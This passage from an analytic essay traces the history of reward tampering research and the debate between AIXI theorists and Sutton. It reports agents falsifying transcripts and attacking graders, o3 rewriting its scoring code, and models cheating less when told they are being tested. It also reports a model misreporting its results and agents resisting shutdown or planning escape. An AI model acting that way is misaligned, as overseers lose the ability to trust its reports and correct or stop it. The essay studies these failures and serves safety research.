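The agents tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones, falsify their transcripts, and interfere with the grading. Everitt and colleagues would class falsifying a transcript as tampering with the inputs to a reward function. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied were clearly interested in altering their transcripts, and about 7% falsified some entries. All the falsified entries they found were small tests, and the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the study. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it saw affected the records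 its graders and monitors use.

Both explanations of motive may be partly right, since hundreds of agents were working on different tasks. An agent could search the same dataset for a solution and for clues about the scorer. But Wijk and colleagues' account better explains why agents that already had the answers kept going.

It doesn't follow that each agent was trying to maximize its own reward. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances of completing their tasks but that would give the others useful information. A few of these experiments ended the volunteer's run, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to survive. The sacrifice was sometimes small, because recruiters looked for agents with little time left and told some that the scorer would fail them anyway. Agents also wrote that they wanted to help their "peers", and OpenAI had trained its models to work together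 in other settings. One agent, quoted in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, decided that the attack was malicious and declined to take part.

The Hugging Face agents seem to have tampered partly because of their training, the influence of other agents and a mistaken belief about how OpenAI would grade them. Their behavior is evidence that capable agents will try to tamper in practice, but much weaker evidence that they do it to maximize reward, as Ring and Orseau's agent does.

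### What the investigators couldn't see

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out earlier incidents in training and later intrusions into its own systems. It also excluded questions about how the behavior had arisen in training. OpenAI could remove private information from the published report, but the researchers state that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted it. They also admit that some decisions about drafting and redactions were affected by their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. A commenter on LessWrong objected to the terms and called for investigators as independent as those who examine transport accidents.

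Companies choose which incidents to disclose, so the published cases don't show how often incidents happen. METR had documented 44 incidents of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The agents' written reasoning is the main evidence about their motives. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was deceptive. They checked what they could by hand but couldn't rule out that the model had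 misled them.

Even an accurate transcript may not reveal why an agent cares about its score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test meant to find out. The researchers trained models on invented documents that changed what the models believed a grader would reward, so that pleasing the grader conflicted with doing what users or developers wanted. Versions of o3 from partway through a training run, before any safety training, often chose what they believed the grader would reward, and did so more as training went on.

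This is better evidence of reward-seeking than o3's exploits on METR's tasks, but it doesn't establish the motive. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* points out that a model may write about its grader without writing why it wants to please the grader. It might value a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else.

Unlike the Q-learning agents in a gridworld, these models have also learned from human writing about reward hacking, so a description they read may have contributed to an exploit. For example, a research paper gave the Hugging Face agents the idea of a scorer that would check their transcripts.

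### Reports from late 2026

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, first noticed models cheating while measuring how much freelance work AI agents could do. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers, described this in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. An agent might, for example, use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. This is gaming, because it misleads whoever judges the work without altering the judging process. The center then built a test for cheating, CheatBench, on which rates ranged from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok. In December, the security company Gray Swan published another comparison, in which rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%, according to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*.

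A low cheating rate may be partly due to the model recognizing a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports tentative results from a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the same sentence, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

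On most of peralice's other tasks, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated. When the automatic grader reported cheating, peralice at first suspected the grader was wrong, because the model's descriptions of its work seemed honest. But the code showed that the model had used different numbers from the ones it reported.

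## Careers and statements as evidence for the explanation

Researchers had disagreed about the risks of AI for many years before most of the reports of tampering by language models, which date from 2025 or later. If the kind of agent they studied explains the disagreement, people who worked on AIXI should have become worried after they took it up, and people who built bounded agents should have stayed calm because their experiments rarely alarmed them. The careers of the best-known researchers fit these predictions only in part. Leike was interested in safety before he came across AIXI, and Hutter published only brief remarks on the danger for about fifteen years after inventing AIXI. Sutton's public case is mostly about whether people should try to control AI at all, which no experiment on reward could settle.

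### Hutter's students and co-authors

Leike explained how he came to the subject in the Future of Life Institute podcast *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). Around 2012 he was doing a master's degree and wondering what to do with his career. He read widely online and became interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its safety, although his own work was in software verification. Then he came across AIXI. Nobody knew at the time how anyone would build general intelligence, but he could at least prove things about AIXI.

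Leike did his doctorate with Hutter at the Australian National University. When the interviewer asked what he had learned from it, he mentioned theorems about AIXI's optimality and about agents that predict one another. He added that, judging from AIXI, advanced agents might learn a model of the world and use it to plan. He didn't mention tampering or shutdown in these answers.

Leike also stayed worried after he gave up the theory. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he said he had spent about six months at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute because he wanted to continue theoretical work. He then decided that experiments were more valuable and joined DeepMind. By 2019 he thought it had been a mistake to get lost in technical details of AIXI that mattered for publishing papers but carried over poorly to real systems.

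He explained the purpose of his later research using the boat race and an Atari game called Hero, in which players earn points by shooting spiders. The agent in Hero learned from a program that predicted human ratings. The agent would stand beside a spider, begin to shoot, and turn away so that the shot missed. It kept doing this because the program rewarded it when a hit looked imminent. In both examples, which came from practical work with learning agents, the agent gamed its reward.

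Legg was interested in the consequences of AI by the end of his work on AIXI. His doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (Legg, 2008), studies universal agents mathematically and ends with the implications of superintelligence. By 2011 he ranked AI first among the century's risks, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. But he also thought that abstract analysis of safety would remain shaky until researchers understood general AI more concretely, a notable doubt from someone trained in limit analysis.

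Despres's *Interview with Shane Legg*, which is undated and hosted on a fan wiki, is a weaker source. In it, Legg said he hoped to make a significant contribution to AI safety, though he didn't expect much, and also hoped to invent a powerful AGI. He listed temporal-difference learning, which Sutton invented, among his research interests, so he knew the other tradition's tools as well.

| Researcher | Connection with AIXI | Evidence of concern about safety |
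| --- | --- | --- |
| Hutter | Inventor, from 2000 | Brief remarks from 2003–05; questions he called open in 2012; joint papers on tampering from 2016 |
| Legg | Doctorate, 2008 | Thesis ends with superintelligence; ranked AI as the century's top risk in 2011 |
| Orseau | Papers with Ring from 2011 | Papers on tampering and survival |
| Leike | Doctorate with Hutter | Interested in safety before he came across AIXI |
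| Everitt | Doctorate, 2019 | Specialized in safety as a student |
| Cohen | Joint papers with Hutter | Works on technical safety |

Only Leike has stated which interest came first. Everitt's thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), is plainly about safety, and a profile written while he was a student, the Lifeboat Foundation's *Tom Everitt, MSc*, lists safety as his specialty. Neither shows whether studying AIXI led him to worry about safety or the reverse. The same question is open for Cohen. Orseau's biography in Muehlhauser's interview gives his goal as building a practical theory of artificial general intelligence and doesn't mention safety, so he may be the best example of someone who met these failures while pursuing the theory for its own sake.

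These six people are also too closely connected to count as six independent cases. Legg and Leike were Hutter's doctoral students, Everitt studied at Hutter's university and wrote with him, and Cohen and Orseau were his co-authors. A single influential colleague or visiting speaker could have affected most of them.

### Worry before theory

Leike's account supports a rival explanation, that people already interested in the dangers of superintelligence chose to study AIXI. Yudkowsky, who tested AIXI against conclusions he had already reached, is a similar case outside Hutter's group.

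Selection of this kind can produce a large difference between groups without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 1,000 students are choosing a research topic, and 100 of them already worry about superintelligence. Half of the worried students choose AIXI, and so do 5% of the others. The AIXI group then has 95 students, of whom 50 (53%) are worried, compared with 50 (5.5%) of the remaining 905. An observer who met the two groups later might easily conclude that studying AIXI had caused the worry.

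Selection can't explain Hutter's case, because there was no theory of AIXI for him to choose until he wrote it. But his case also gives the original explanation little support. He knew the formula better than anyone, yet he still described the main questions as open while his students and co-authors were publishing on its failures.

### What changed between 2000 and 2016

The formula for AIXI has not changed since 2000, but its theorists took up safety questions at uneven intervals. Ring and Orseau published the delusion box in 2011, and the papers on death, self-modification, value reinforcement learning and interruption all appeared in 2016. Something other than the formula must have affected the timing.

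Organizations devoted to AI risk are one possible source of evidence. According to Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, the Singularity Institute was founded in 2000 and the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Much of the early discussion took place in these centers and in online communities. Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Burden suggests that the book's publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed.

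The AIXI researchers had plenty of contact with these organizations. Legg won a $10,000 prize connected with the Singularity Institute. After the institute became MIRI, it published Muehlhauser's interview with Orseau and worked with Leike on a version of AIXI that can model similar agents as part of its world. Orseau co-wrote a paper on interruption with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, where Leike also worked.

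This contact may have resulted partly from the theory. Burden describes how safety researchers in the 2000s began to use decision theory and Bayesian probability, and to think of an advanced AI as an agent that maximizes expected value. AIXI is a complete mathematical description of such an agent, so a safety organization looking for collaborators would have found Hutter's students more useful than a researcher who tuned the step sizes of learning algorithms.

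But contact is not enough to produce alarm. Sutton led DeepMind's laboratory in Edmonton until the company closed it in 2023, so he worked for the same company as its co-founder, Legg, and, for some of that time, Leike, Everitt and Orseau. Contact with safety organizations also doesn't easily explain Ring and Orseau's first results. They won a theory prize at the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, a meeting for people who wanted to build it, two years before MIRI interviewed Orseau.

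### Schmidhuber, Ring and Silver

Jürgen Schmidhuber was closer to AIXI's origins than almost anyone except Hutter. One of his research grants supported Hutter's early work, and USI's notice of the defense of Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), lists Schmidhuber as co-advisor. If working with optimal agents reliably made researchers alarmed about AI, he should have been alarmed.

In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011), Schmidhuber answered questions a LessWrong member had sent to experts. He thought it quite likely that, within the next few decades, an AI would raise itself to vastly superhuman intelligence within hours or days, mostly because some of his group's work seemed "almost there". He also thought every attempt to guarantee that only friendly AIs would exist was doomed. He expected that once somebody published a practical recipe for self-improving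 AI, users would give their AIs many different goals, some conflicting with human goals. Physical resources would then determine which AIs multiplied, and he expected the survivors to decide in hindsight which values had been good.

When asked how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe people out, Schmidhuber said only that the probability was low for the next few months. One reader accepted his prediction about the recipe but, unlike Schmidhuber, concluded that nobody should publish it.

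Schmidhuber's forecast also doesn't depend on tampering. He expected conflict to come from the goals that users would choose, so even a perfectly obedient AI could cause it. In remarks collected by organism.earth, he compares the rise of AI to the origin of life on Earth and expects AIs to spread through the galaxy to places where people can't follow. Sutton speaks of AI similarly, though he spent his career on the opposite kind of agent.

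Mark Ring's case is more complicated. Before he and Orseau wrote about the delusion box, Ring was known for research on continual learning, the subject of his 1994 dissertation and now a central interest of the Alberta group. Sutton and Barto also credit him in their textbook. So his background in bounded learning agents didn't prevent him from seeing how a reward-seeker might fail. Yet he published the result when he turned to optimal agents, which gives the explanation some support. But he wrote the paper with Orseau, so it's unclear from the paper which of them had the idea first.

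David Silver took his doctorate at Alberta, where Sutton was one of his supervisors. He also co-wrote *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), which introduced MC-AIXI-CTW, the program that learned to play Pacman. So at least one leading Alberta graduate knew Hutter's formula in detail. Silver also stayed close to Sutton's research. A lecture by Sutton (2025), *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, drew on a paper he and Silver had just written about agents that learn from their own experience.

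Silver's co-authorship rules out the simplest version of the explanation, in which Alberta researchers never encountered the idea of an optimal agent, though it doesn't show what he thinks about the risk of extinction. People who approximate AIXI have to make a very large calculation manageable, and they can do that for years without asking what the agent would do if it could reach its sensors. Unless they ask, reasoning about the limit won't show them the problem of tampering.

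People can also become alarmed without studying AIXI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks. Both have since signed public letters about the dangers of AI, and Bengio has warned that agents designed to preserve themselves could be catastrophic. In 2011, Schmidhuber reported that most AI researchers didn't consider the risks relevant yet. The lack of concern in Alberta was ordinary at the time, so the early concern around AIXI needs more explanation than the lack of it elsewhere.

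### Sutton on succession

Sutton set out his view of advanced AI most fully in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, the argument has four steps:

1. No government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
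4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AIs, or humans enhanced by AI, will inevitably succeed present-day people. He places this change among the great stages of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and living things. Evolution produced beings that can reproduce without understanding how they work. People are now beginning to design intelligent beings, which will design others in turn. He thinks we can choose to regard these AIs as our offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified.

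Patel accepted all four steps, and so could many people who work on safety. The last step is close to Cohen and Hutter's argument about competition for energy, but they call the outcome a catastrophe. Sutton thinks succession could turn out well or badly, and he encourages people to think positively about it.

Patel objected that kinship isn't enough, since nobody would hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were human. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over what happens now, including who controls nuclear weapons. He also said that people's attitudes toward change depend on how good the present seems to them, and that he considers it "pretty bad".

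Patel then compared AI with children, saying that parents shouldn't plan a child's whole career but do try to teach honesty and a refusal to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on. He accepted that people teach their children general principles, and added that any change should be voluntary. But he thought it rather aggressive for people to insist that the future develop as they want, because others want something different, which leads to conflict.

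The reply about influence is weak. Most people can't control nuclear weapons, but that is hardly a reason to accept another power they can't control. His point about disagreement is stronger, because anyone who wants to align an AI with human values has to decide whose values to use.

### Sutton on control and fear

Sutton made a more political version of the argument at a conference in Edmonton in May 2025. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he objected to letters calling for a pause in AI development, to limits on computing power and to proposals to align AIs with people's goals. He compared these with attempts to control people through tariffs, economic sanctions and restrictions on speech, which he thinks are also driven by fear. He prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines with different goals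 work together for mutual benefit, though he admitted that humans are often bad at it.

Hemmadi (2025), in *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’*, contrasted this warning with the concerns of Hinton and Bengio and wrote that Sutton "doesn't buy the existential argument". In the abstract of his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton again rejects central control based on fear or safety and asks people to meet AI with courage, pride and a sense of adventure.

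Sutton compares aligning AIs to controlling people, but a person already has goals when a government restricts them, whereas a designer decides what an AI will pursue before it exists. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto tell designers to choose a reward that truly indicates what the designers want. If that is good practice for a robot that collects cans, it isn't clear why it becomes objectionable for a more powerful machine. Sutton could answer that he objects to one authority choosing the goals of every AI, and that many designers making their own choices would be fine. That would fit his preference for decentralization, but each designer would still have the problem of making an AI do what the designer wants.

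Evidence about reward tampering has little bearing on how much control people deserve. Someone could believe that every advanced agent will resist shutdown and still think people have no right to an off switch, or doubt that any agent will resist and still want a law that requires one.

The evidence does bear on Sutton's hopes for cooperation. Once Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent can set its own reward to the maximum, it has nothing to gain from a partner except help in surviving. Cohen thinks a weaker agent would behave well as long as people could switch it off. If advanced agents were like this, they would cooperate only while they needed to. An agent that manipulated its human judges would also break Sutton's condition that change be voluntary, and people would find it harder to take pride in successors that spent the galaxy's resources on protecting their own reward signal. Sutton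 grants that some successions would be bad, so he has reason to care which kind of agent people build.

Sutton has also described a failure of this general sort. He told Patel that future AIs might send out copies of themselves to learn about a distant place or subject, and then absorb what the copies learned. The returning information could contain viruses or hidden goals that change or even destroy the mind receiving it. Everitt and colleagues used idealized agents to analyze a similar case, in which somebody else rewrites an agent's goals. Sutton reached his example by imagining very capable machines, not by running a small experiment. But he described the problem as a danger to the AI, which would need good security against it, whereas safety researchers usually ask what an AI's hidden goals would mean for people.

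### Dates and goals

Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain very little of the disagreement. In 2011 Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, and he still expected general AI around that year in a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. In BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”* (March 2025), Sutton put the chance of human-like AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040.

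Sutton's date for even odds is twelve years later than Legg's. That difference might affect how urgently someone works, but a one-in-four chance within about five years would alarm anyone who expected such an AI to be dangerous. Schmidhuber also expected rapid self-improvement within decades, and he wasn't alarmed either.

A disagreement about which systems have goals may matter more. Sutton told Patel that a large language model has no real goal, because predicting the next word doesn't change anything in the world. He made a partial exception for models trained to find mathematical proofs. On this view, a language model's misbehavior is poor evidence about intelligent agents. He doesn't expect such models to lead to full intelligence. In the BetaKit interview, he said their errors are dangerous mainly because people are gullible enough to believe them.

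The theory of tampering applies best to the agents that Sutton does expect to become intelligent. He described intelligence to Patel as taking in a stream of sensation, action and reward and changing one's actions to increase the reward. By that definition, a robot that gets more reward by covering its camera has acted intelligently. His doubts about language models therefore give him no reason to dismiss the danger from continual learners that seek reward.

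When Sutton gave his talk in February 2026, METR had already reported that o3 rewrote the programs that graded it. If he was optimistic mainly because such failures were rare, the report might have made him less so, but he repeated the case he had made nine months earlier. This is only weak evidence that his main reason was a different one, since he may not have read the report and wouldn't regard o3 as the right kind of agent.

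Sutton has also told BetaKit that "the concerns are overblown", which is a judgment about facts as well as values. His experience could have encouraged this view, since researchers usually dealt with reward gaming by correcting the reward and rerunning the experiment. But he didn't cite anything he saw in experiments when he made his argument to Patel.

Sutton's statements are easy to find because reporters want to interview a Turing Award winner. They are poor evidence about his colleagues and former students, who may disagree with him. Amii, the institute that hosts the Edmonton conference, includes responsible AI among its themes, but the term covers much more than loss of control. To establish that Alberta produced no safety researchers, someone would have to trace its graduates and ask them what they work on. It would be even more useful to ask what had changed their minds, and whether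 tampering by a continual learner they had built would change them.

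## Whether large-scale practice would have found reward tampering unaided

If nobody had defined AIXI or written about delusion boxes, companies would presumably still have trained language models to write software, and some of those models would have interfered with the programs that graded them. Whether anyone would have discovered reward tampering this way depends on what counts as a discovery. In the early 1980s, for example, Lenat found one of Eurisko's heuristics falsifying its record, but he called it a bug.

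Nobody can rerun history without the theory, so the evidence has to come from how people responded when they encountered tampering without the theory in mind. A developer who had never heard of the theory but described tampering as a general danger would suggest that practice was enough, while a long series of repairs that nobody connected would suggest the opposite.

### Tampering, noticing and recognition

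Discovery in the full sense takes three events, and each has its own conditions.

| Event | What it requires | What can prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent tampers | A reward process within reach, and enough ability or luck to find a change that pays | The reward code runs outside the simulation, or episodes end too soon |
| Someone notices | A suspicious score, or people who read the logs | The score looks ordinary and nobody reads the run |
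| Someone recognizes a general problem | A concept that connects this case with others | An engineer repairs the fault and moves on |

Developers are much more likely to notice reward tampering when an agent runs at large scale. Suppose an agent tampers in 1% of 10,000 runs and its developers read a random 2% of all runs. The chance that they read at least one of the 100 cases of tampering is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. With a million runs at the same rates, they are practically certain to read one.

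Scale may not help as much with recognition. If each case had an independent 1% chance of leading someone to recognize a general problem, 300 cases would give a 95% chance that somebody would recognize it. But engineers share training, tools and deadlines, so the chances aren't independent. If they all lack the concept of reward tampering, they may still see each case as just a bug after a thousand cases.

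Whether developers notice tampering also depends on how much it raises the score. The people running Eurisko, the program-repair experiment and METR's research tasks all began to investigate because something had scored too well. Developers might mistake tampering that raised a score from 60% to 70% for progress.

### Why practice might have been enough

Eurisko and the repair program both tampered, though neither was based on a theory of optimal agents, and their users noticed. Coding agents made such cases far more likely, because an agent that writes software usually has to run tests on it. Steven Byrnes gives a simple example in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a criticism of Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). An agent earns points when its code passes a set of tests, and it replaces the tests with a line that always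 reports success.

Developers also have a commercial reason to care, since customers won't keep paying for software that only appears to work. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that this pressure could force companies to solve the general problem. The commenter imagined a million AI researchers that write convincing papers with false results and code that passes its tests but fails in use. In that scenario, if every patch soon stopped working, AI would stop improving until somebody found a theoretical remedy.

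Byrnes thought companies could avoid the problem for a while by giving a person a reward button and telling them to wait before pressing it. Suppose an AI can run either a real business or a sham. The sham impresses its owner 90% of the time at first but survives a year of checks only 5% of the time. The real business impresses its owner 60% of the time and survives the year 50% of the time. The AI will learn to run shams if the owner rewards first impressions, but real businesses if the owner waits a year, provided it can learn from such rare rewards. The owner doesn't have to understand the business, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

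This works until the AI can seize the button. Profit therefore gives companies a reason to fix failures that cost them money, but they could keep earning money from an AI that would seize the button if it could.

Byrnes also expected companies to correct o3's dishonesty very soon, without new ideas. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 suggests he was too optimistic, although its examples from that model were of gaming, so they are only indirect evidence about tampering. But if a fault keeps returning after engineers thought they had fixed it, they have a reason to look for a common cause.

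### The usual agent debugging loop

Byrnes calls the ordinary way of developing these systems "the usual agent debugging loop". An engineer trains an agent and watches what it does. If it does something unwanted, the engineer turns it off, changes the reward function or the training environment, and tries again. For the boat that circled in a lagoon, the engineer could reward it for passing points along the course or remove the targets it kept hitting.

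Engineers can find and fix cases of reward tampering without a general theory of it, which is the main reason to doubt that practice would have produced one. If an agent overwrites its tests, an engineer can make the test files read-only. This fix is easy and correct, and it gives the engineer no reason to ask what the agent would do to the timer or the person reading the results.

Fixing the tampering that developers detect can also hide the tampering they don't. Suppose an agent has learned 50 ways to tamper and its developers can detect 45 of them. Once they have fixed those 45, they see no tampering, although the agent still has the other five. Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) compares a penalty for lying with a penalty for getting caught lying. The two are the same reward function, because nobody can penalize a lie that goes undetected.

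Byrnes expects the loop to work for a while and then fail badly. An AI that plans well enough will plan around the engineer's intervention, as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might behave well while it prepares to copy itself somewhere the engineer can't reach. He concedes that warning signs may come first, such as clumsy attempts to hide misbehavior, but he thinks developers would train those away and wrongly believe they had solved the problem.

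The weak point in this argument is the assumption that engineers treat every fault separately. In 1999, Andrew Ng and his co-authors proposed a remedy for badly chosen shaping rewards in general, and the researchers who collected anecdotes from digital evolution also saw a common pattern in their cases. So practitioners did generalize about gaming without help from AIXI. But they concluded that they should choose better measures, which would not have stopped the repair program from deleting its answer files.

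### Rewards that adapt to the user

Silver and Sutton's chapter is a plan for agents that learn mainly from their own experience, so it shows how two leading practitioners approached rewards outside the simulator. They want rewards to come from the effects of an agent's actions, such as a user's sleep or exam results, because an expert who rates an action before its effects are known may reject a good idea that experts don't yet appreciate.

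No single measurement can express everything a user might want, so a neural network would combine several of them according to the user's goal. In a simplified form, the reward at step $t$ would be

$$r_t = \sum_i w_i\,x_{i,t}$$

where the $x_{i,t}$ are measurements and the $w_i$ are weights. For a user who asks to get fitter, the measurements might be heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the weights to increase that satisfaction. Silver and Sutton call this a two-level optimization, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the measurements as the lower-level one.

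They argue that people could often correct a bad reward this way, gradually and by trial and error. If a paperclip-making AI began to alarm people, its reward would change before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

Byrnes points out that the fitness agent could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. Under Silver and Sutton's scheme, the user would then complain and the weight on steps would fall. But nothing corrects the feedback itself in the same way, so an agent that pressures the user into reporting satisfaction raises the number that should have exposed it. Silver and Sutton note in a footnote that user feedback could be viewed as the agent's single overall reward, and Byrnes replies that the agent would then have a reason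 to coerce or alter the user. He compares the adjustable weights to a hundred-dimensional "snake pit" because he thinks a capable agent would do something dangerous under any setting of them.

One commenter thought AI researchers would find this unconvincing, because an agent that is still forming its values is too weak to coerce anyone and would receive negative feedback if it tried. Byrnes replied with the analogy of a chess program, which learns early that losing its queen is bad but later discovers positions where sacrificing the queen wins. His answer is persuasive for agents that never stop learning, the kind Silver and Sutton propose, but less so for an agent whose training ends while it is still weak.

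Byrnes says the flaws in the proposal were already well known in 2011, and cites Dewey's paper from that year on agents that take over the source of their reward. By 2020, Armstrong and colleagues had worked out conditions under which an agent can safely learn a reward function while acting. They call a learning process "unriggable" if the agent's actions don't change, on average, what it learns about its reward.

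Suppose the fitness agent thinks its user is equally likely to want exercise or rest, and it could earn a reward of 0.5 for exercise or 0.9 for rest. It expects 0.7 if it asks a neutral question, but gets 0.9 if it can talk the user into choosing rest. In an unriggable process, the average chance of learning "rest" would stay at one half however the agent phrased the question. Armstrong and colleagues also define a stricter condition, "uninfluenceable". Any process that meets it is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenced.

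Silver and Sutton cite Nick Bostrom's 2003 essay on paperclips but none of the theoretical work on tampering. They thank Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, for comments. They had evidently heard that an AI might pursue the wrong goal, and their answer was a version of the debugging loop, run by the user. This is limited support for the view that experience with reinforcement learning doesn't by itself lead people to think about tampering, because the chapter is short and offers only a sketch. Silver also said in a DeepMind podcast that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research.

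Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and Byrnes answered him there. In December 2025 Byrnes still called the proposal flawed, but he credited its authors with offering one, which he thinks most researchers in the field don't do. He estimated that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be.

### Why no clean test exists

By 2025, almost everyone who might have discovered tampering had already heard of it. Legg wrote his doctorate under Hutter before co-founding DeepMind. In 2016, Amodei, Olah and their co-authors described tampering to people who trained neural networks. METR's staff already expected cheating and had a name for what they found.

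The models had also read about reward tampering, which Byrnes says matters more for a language model than for a person. People often imitate one another, but in his view they do so because they want to, and they may avoid a hobby that someone they despise has taken up. A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text, and it then writes what it predicts. A model that has read many accounts of programs faking their test results can therefore write such a program without ever being rewarded for one.

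The bias could go either way. Stories about reward hacking might teach a model how to do it, or teach it that people disapprove. Engineers who know the theory might catch tampering sooner, or they might protect the grader so well that no tampering occurs. So the events of 2025 and 2026 don't show how often a model would tamper if it hadn't read such stories, or how quickly engineers who didn't know the theory would understand why.

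Ineffable Intelligence, a company Silver founded, may provide a partial test. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reported in February 2026 that the company would build agents that learn by trial and error instead of mainly from internet text. Sequoia Capital, an investor, says in its announcement *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company uses no human data at all. Kahn (2026) put the company's value at $5 billion in September in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*.

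If one of these agents tampered with its reward, it couldn't have copied the idea from a text, so this would be good evidence that large-scale learners tamper without being taught to. It would be poor evidence about whether engineers would recognize the problem unaided, because the company's engineers could have read about it and its founder has been closely involved in a public argument about it.

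To test recognition separately, researchers could give programmers who had never heard of reward tampering several records of it from unrelated systems, and ask each programmer for a diagnosis and a repair. A second group would get the same records and one page explaining the concept. If the first group mostly blocked the specific methods in the records and the second moved the grader out of the system's reach, the concept would have made a practical difference.

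### What early warning achieved

The clearest benefit of the early work was that it gave researchers time. Ring, Orseau and Dewey published their arguments fourteen years before METR reported that o3 had rewritten its scoring programs, and Leike and his co-authors released their gridworlds eight years before that report. Researchers used the time to build environments in which agents could tamper with their rewards, and to propose remedies such as decoupled approval and unriggable learning.

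They also named the problem, but the names have been less useful than they could have been. METR reports a single rate for reward hacking that covers both gaming and tampering. Byrnes remarks in *Reward Function Design* (2025) that the meaning of "reward hacking" had shifted within about a year, and he treats wireheading as a special case of it. An engineer who uses one name for both gaming and tampering may try to fix the measure when the grader needs protection.

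Some remedies limit what agents can achieve. Byrnes describes a DeepMind method called MONA, which is meant to prevent agents from carrying out effective long-term strategies that people don't understand. Silver and Sutton consider discovering such strategies one of the main attractions of learning from experience. Byrnes agrees with them that powerful AI will probably need long-term goals, though he regrets it, and he considers MONA too limiting. A company that fully accepted the warning could still reject a remedy because it limited agents too much.

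Early warning of reward tampering didn't keep graders out of agents' reach. Lenat had protected part of Eurisko's code from modification by 1983, yet o3 could still overwrite the function that scored it. This kind of protection was an old and simple remedy, but developers seem to have lacked enough reason to accept the inconvenience of applying it everywhere before an agent had caused trouble.

The value of the theorists' warning also depends on when people would otherwise have understood the problem. If coding agents would have made it obvious by 2026, the warning mattered mainly because it led others to prepare earlier. If engineers would still be fixing one exploit after another without understanding the underlying problem, the theorists also contributed that understanding. The history of Eurisko and the repair program makes the second possibility plausible, but those were a handful of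 cases over decades, and coding agents can produce more than that in a day.

### Shutdown avoidance

People can learn from an agent's mistakes only while they can correct it. If an agent rewrites its tests, its developers can usually restore them and retrain the agent, but they may not get another attempt if it succeeds in avoiding shutdown.

Byrnes explains this with a common design in which an agent judges its plans by a learned estimate of future reward. After the agent carries out a plan, the reward it receives corrects the estimate. This works for a plan to steer a boat, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward function.

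Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of permanent success each time it tries to escape control, and its developers need to see 100 attempts before they recognize a general problem. The chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. So the developers would more likely than not lose control of the agent before they recognized the problem.

The early attempts may be harmless, though. A small network learned to disable its off switch in a gridworld, and language models kept working after a script should have stopped them, but in each case people could still end the program by other means. One commenter on Byrnes's essay thought someone sympathetic to Silver would rely on this and expect developers to have time to fix the problem before AI could do irreversible damage. Byrnes replied that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution. Another commenter said failures would be welcome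 if they came early enough to make companies invest in safety, and a third objected that companies hadn't learned from past failures.

Silver and Sutton say an experienced agent could learn to get around malfunctioning hardware, and they list this as a safety benefit. The same ability would help an agent get around an off switch, which to the agent is also hardware that stops its work.

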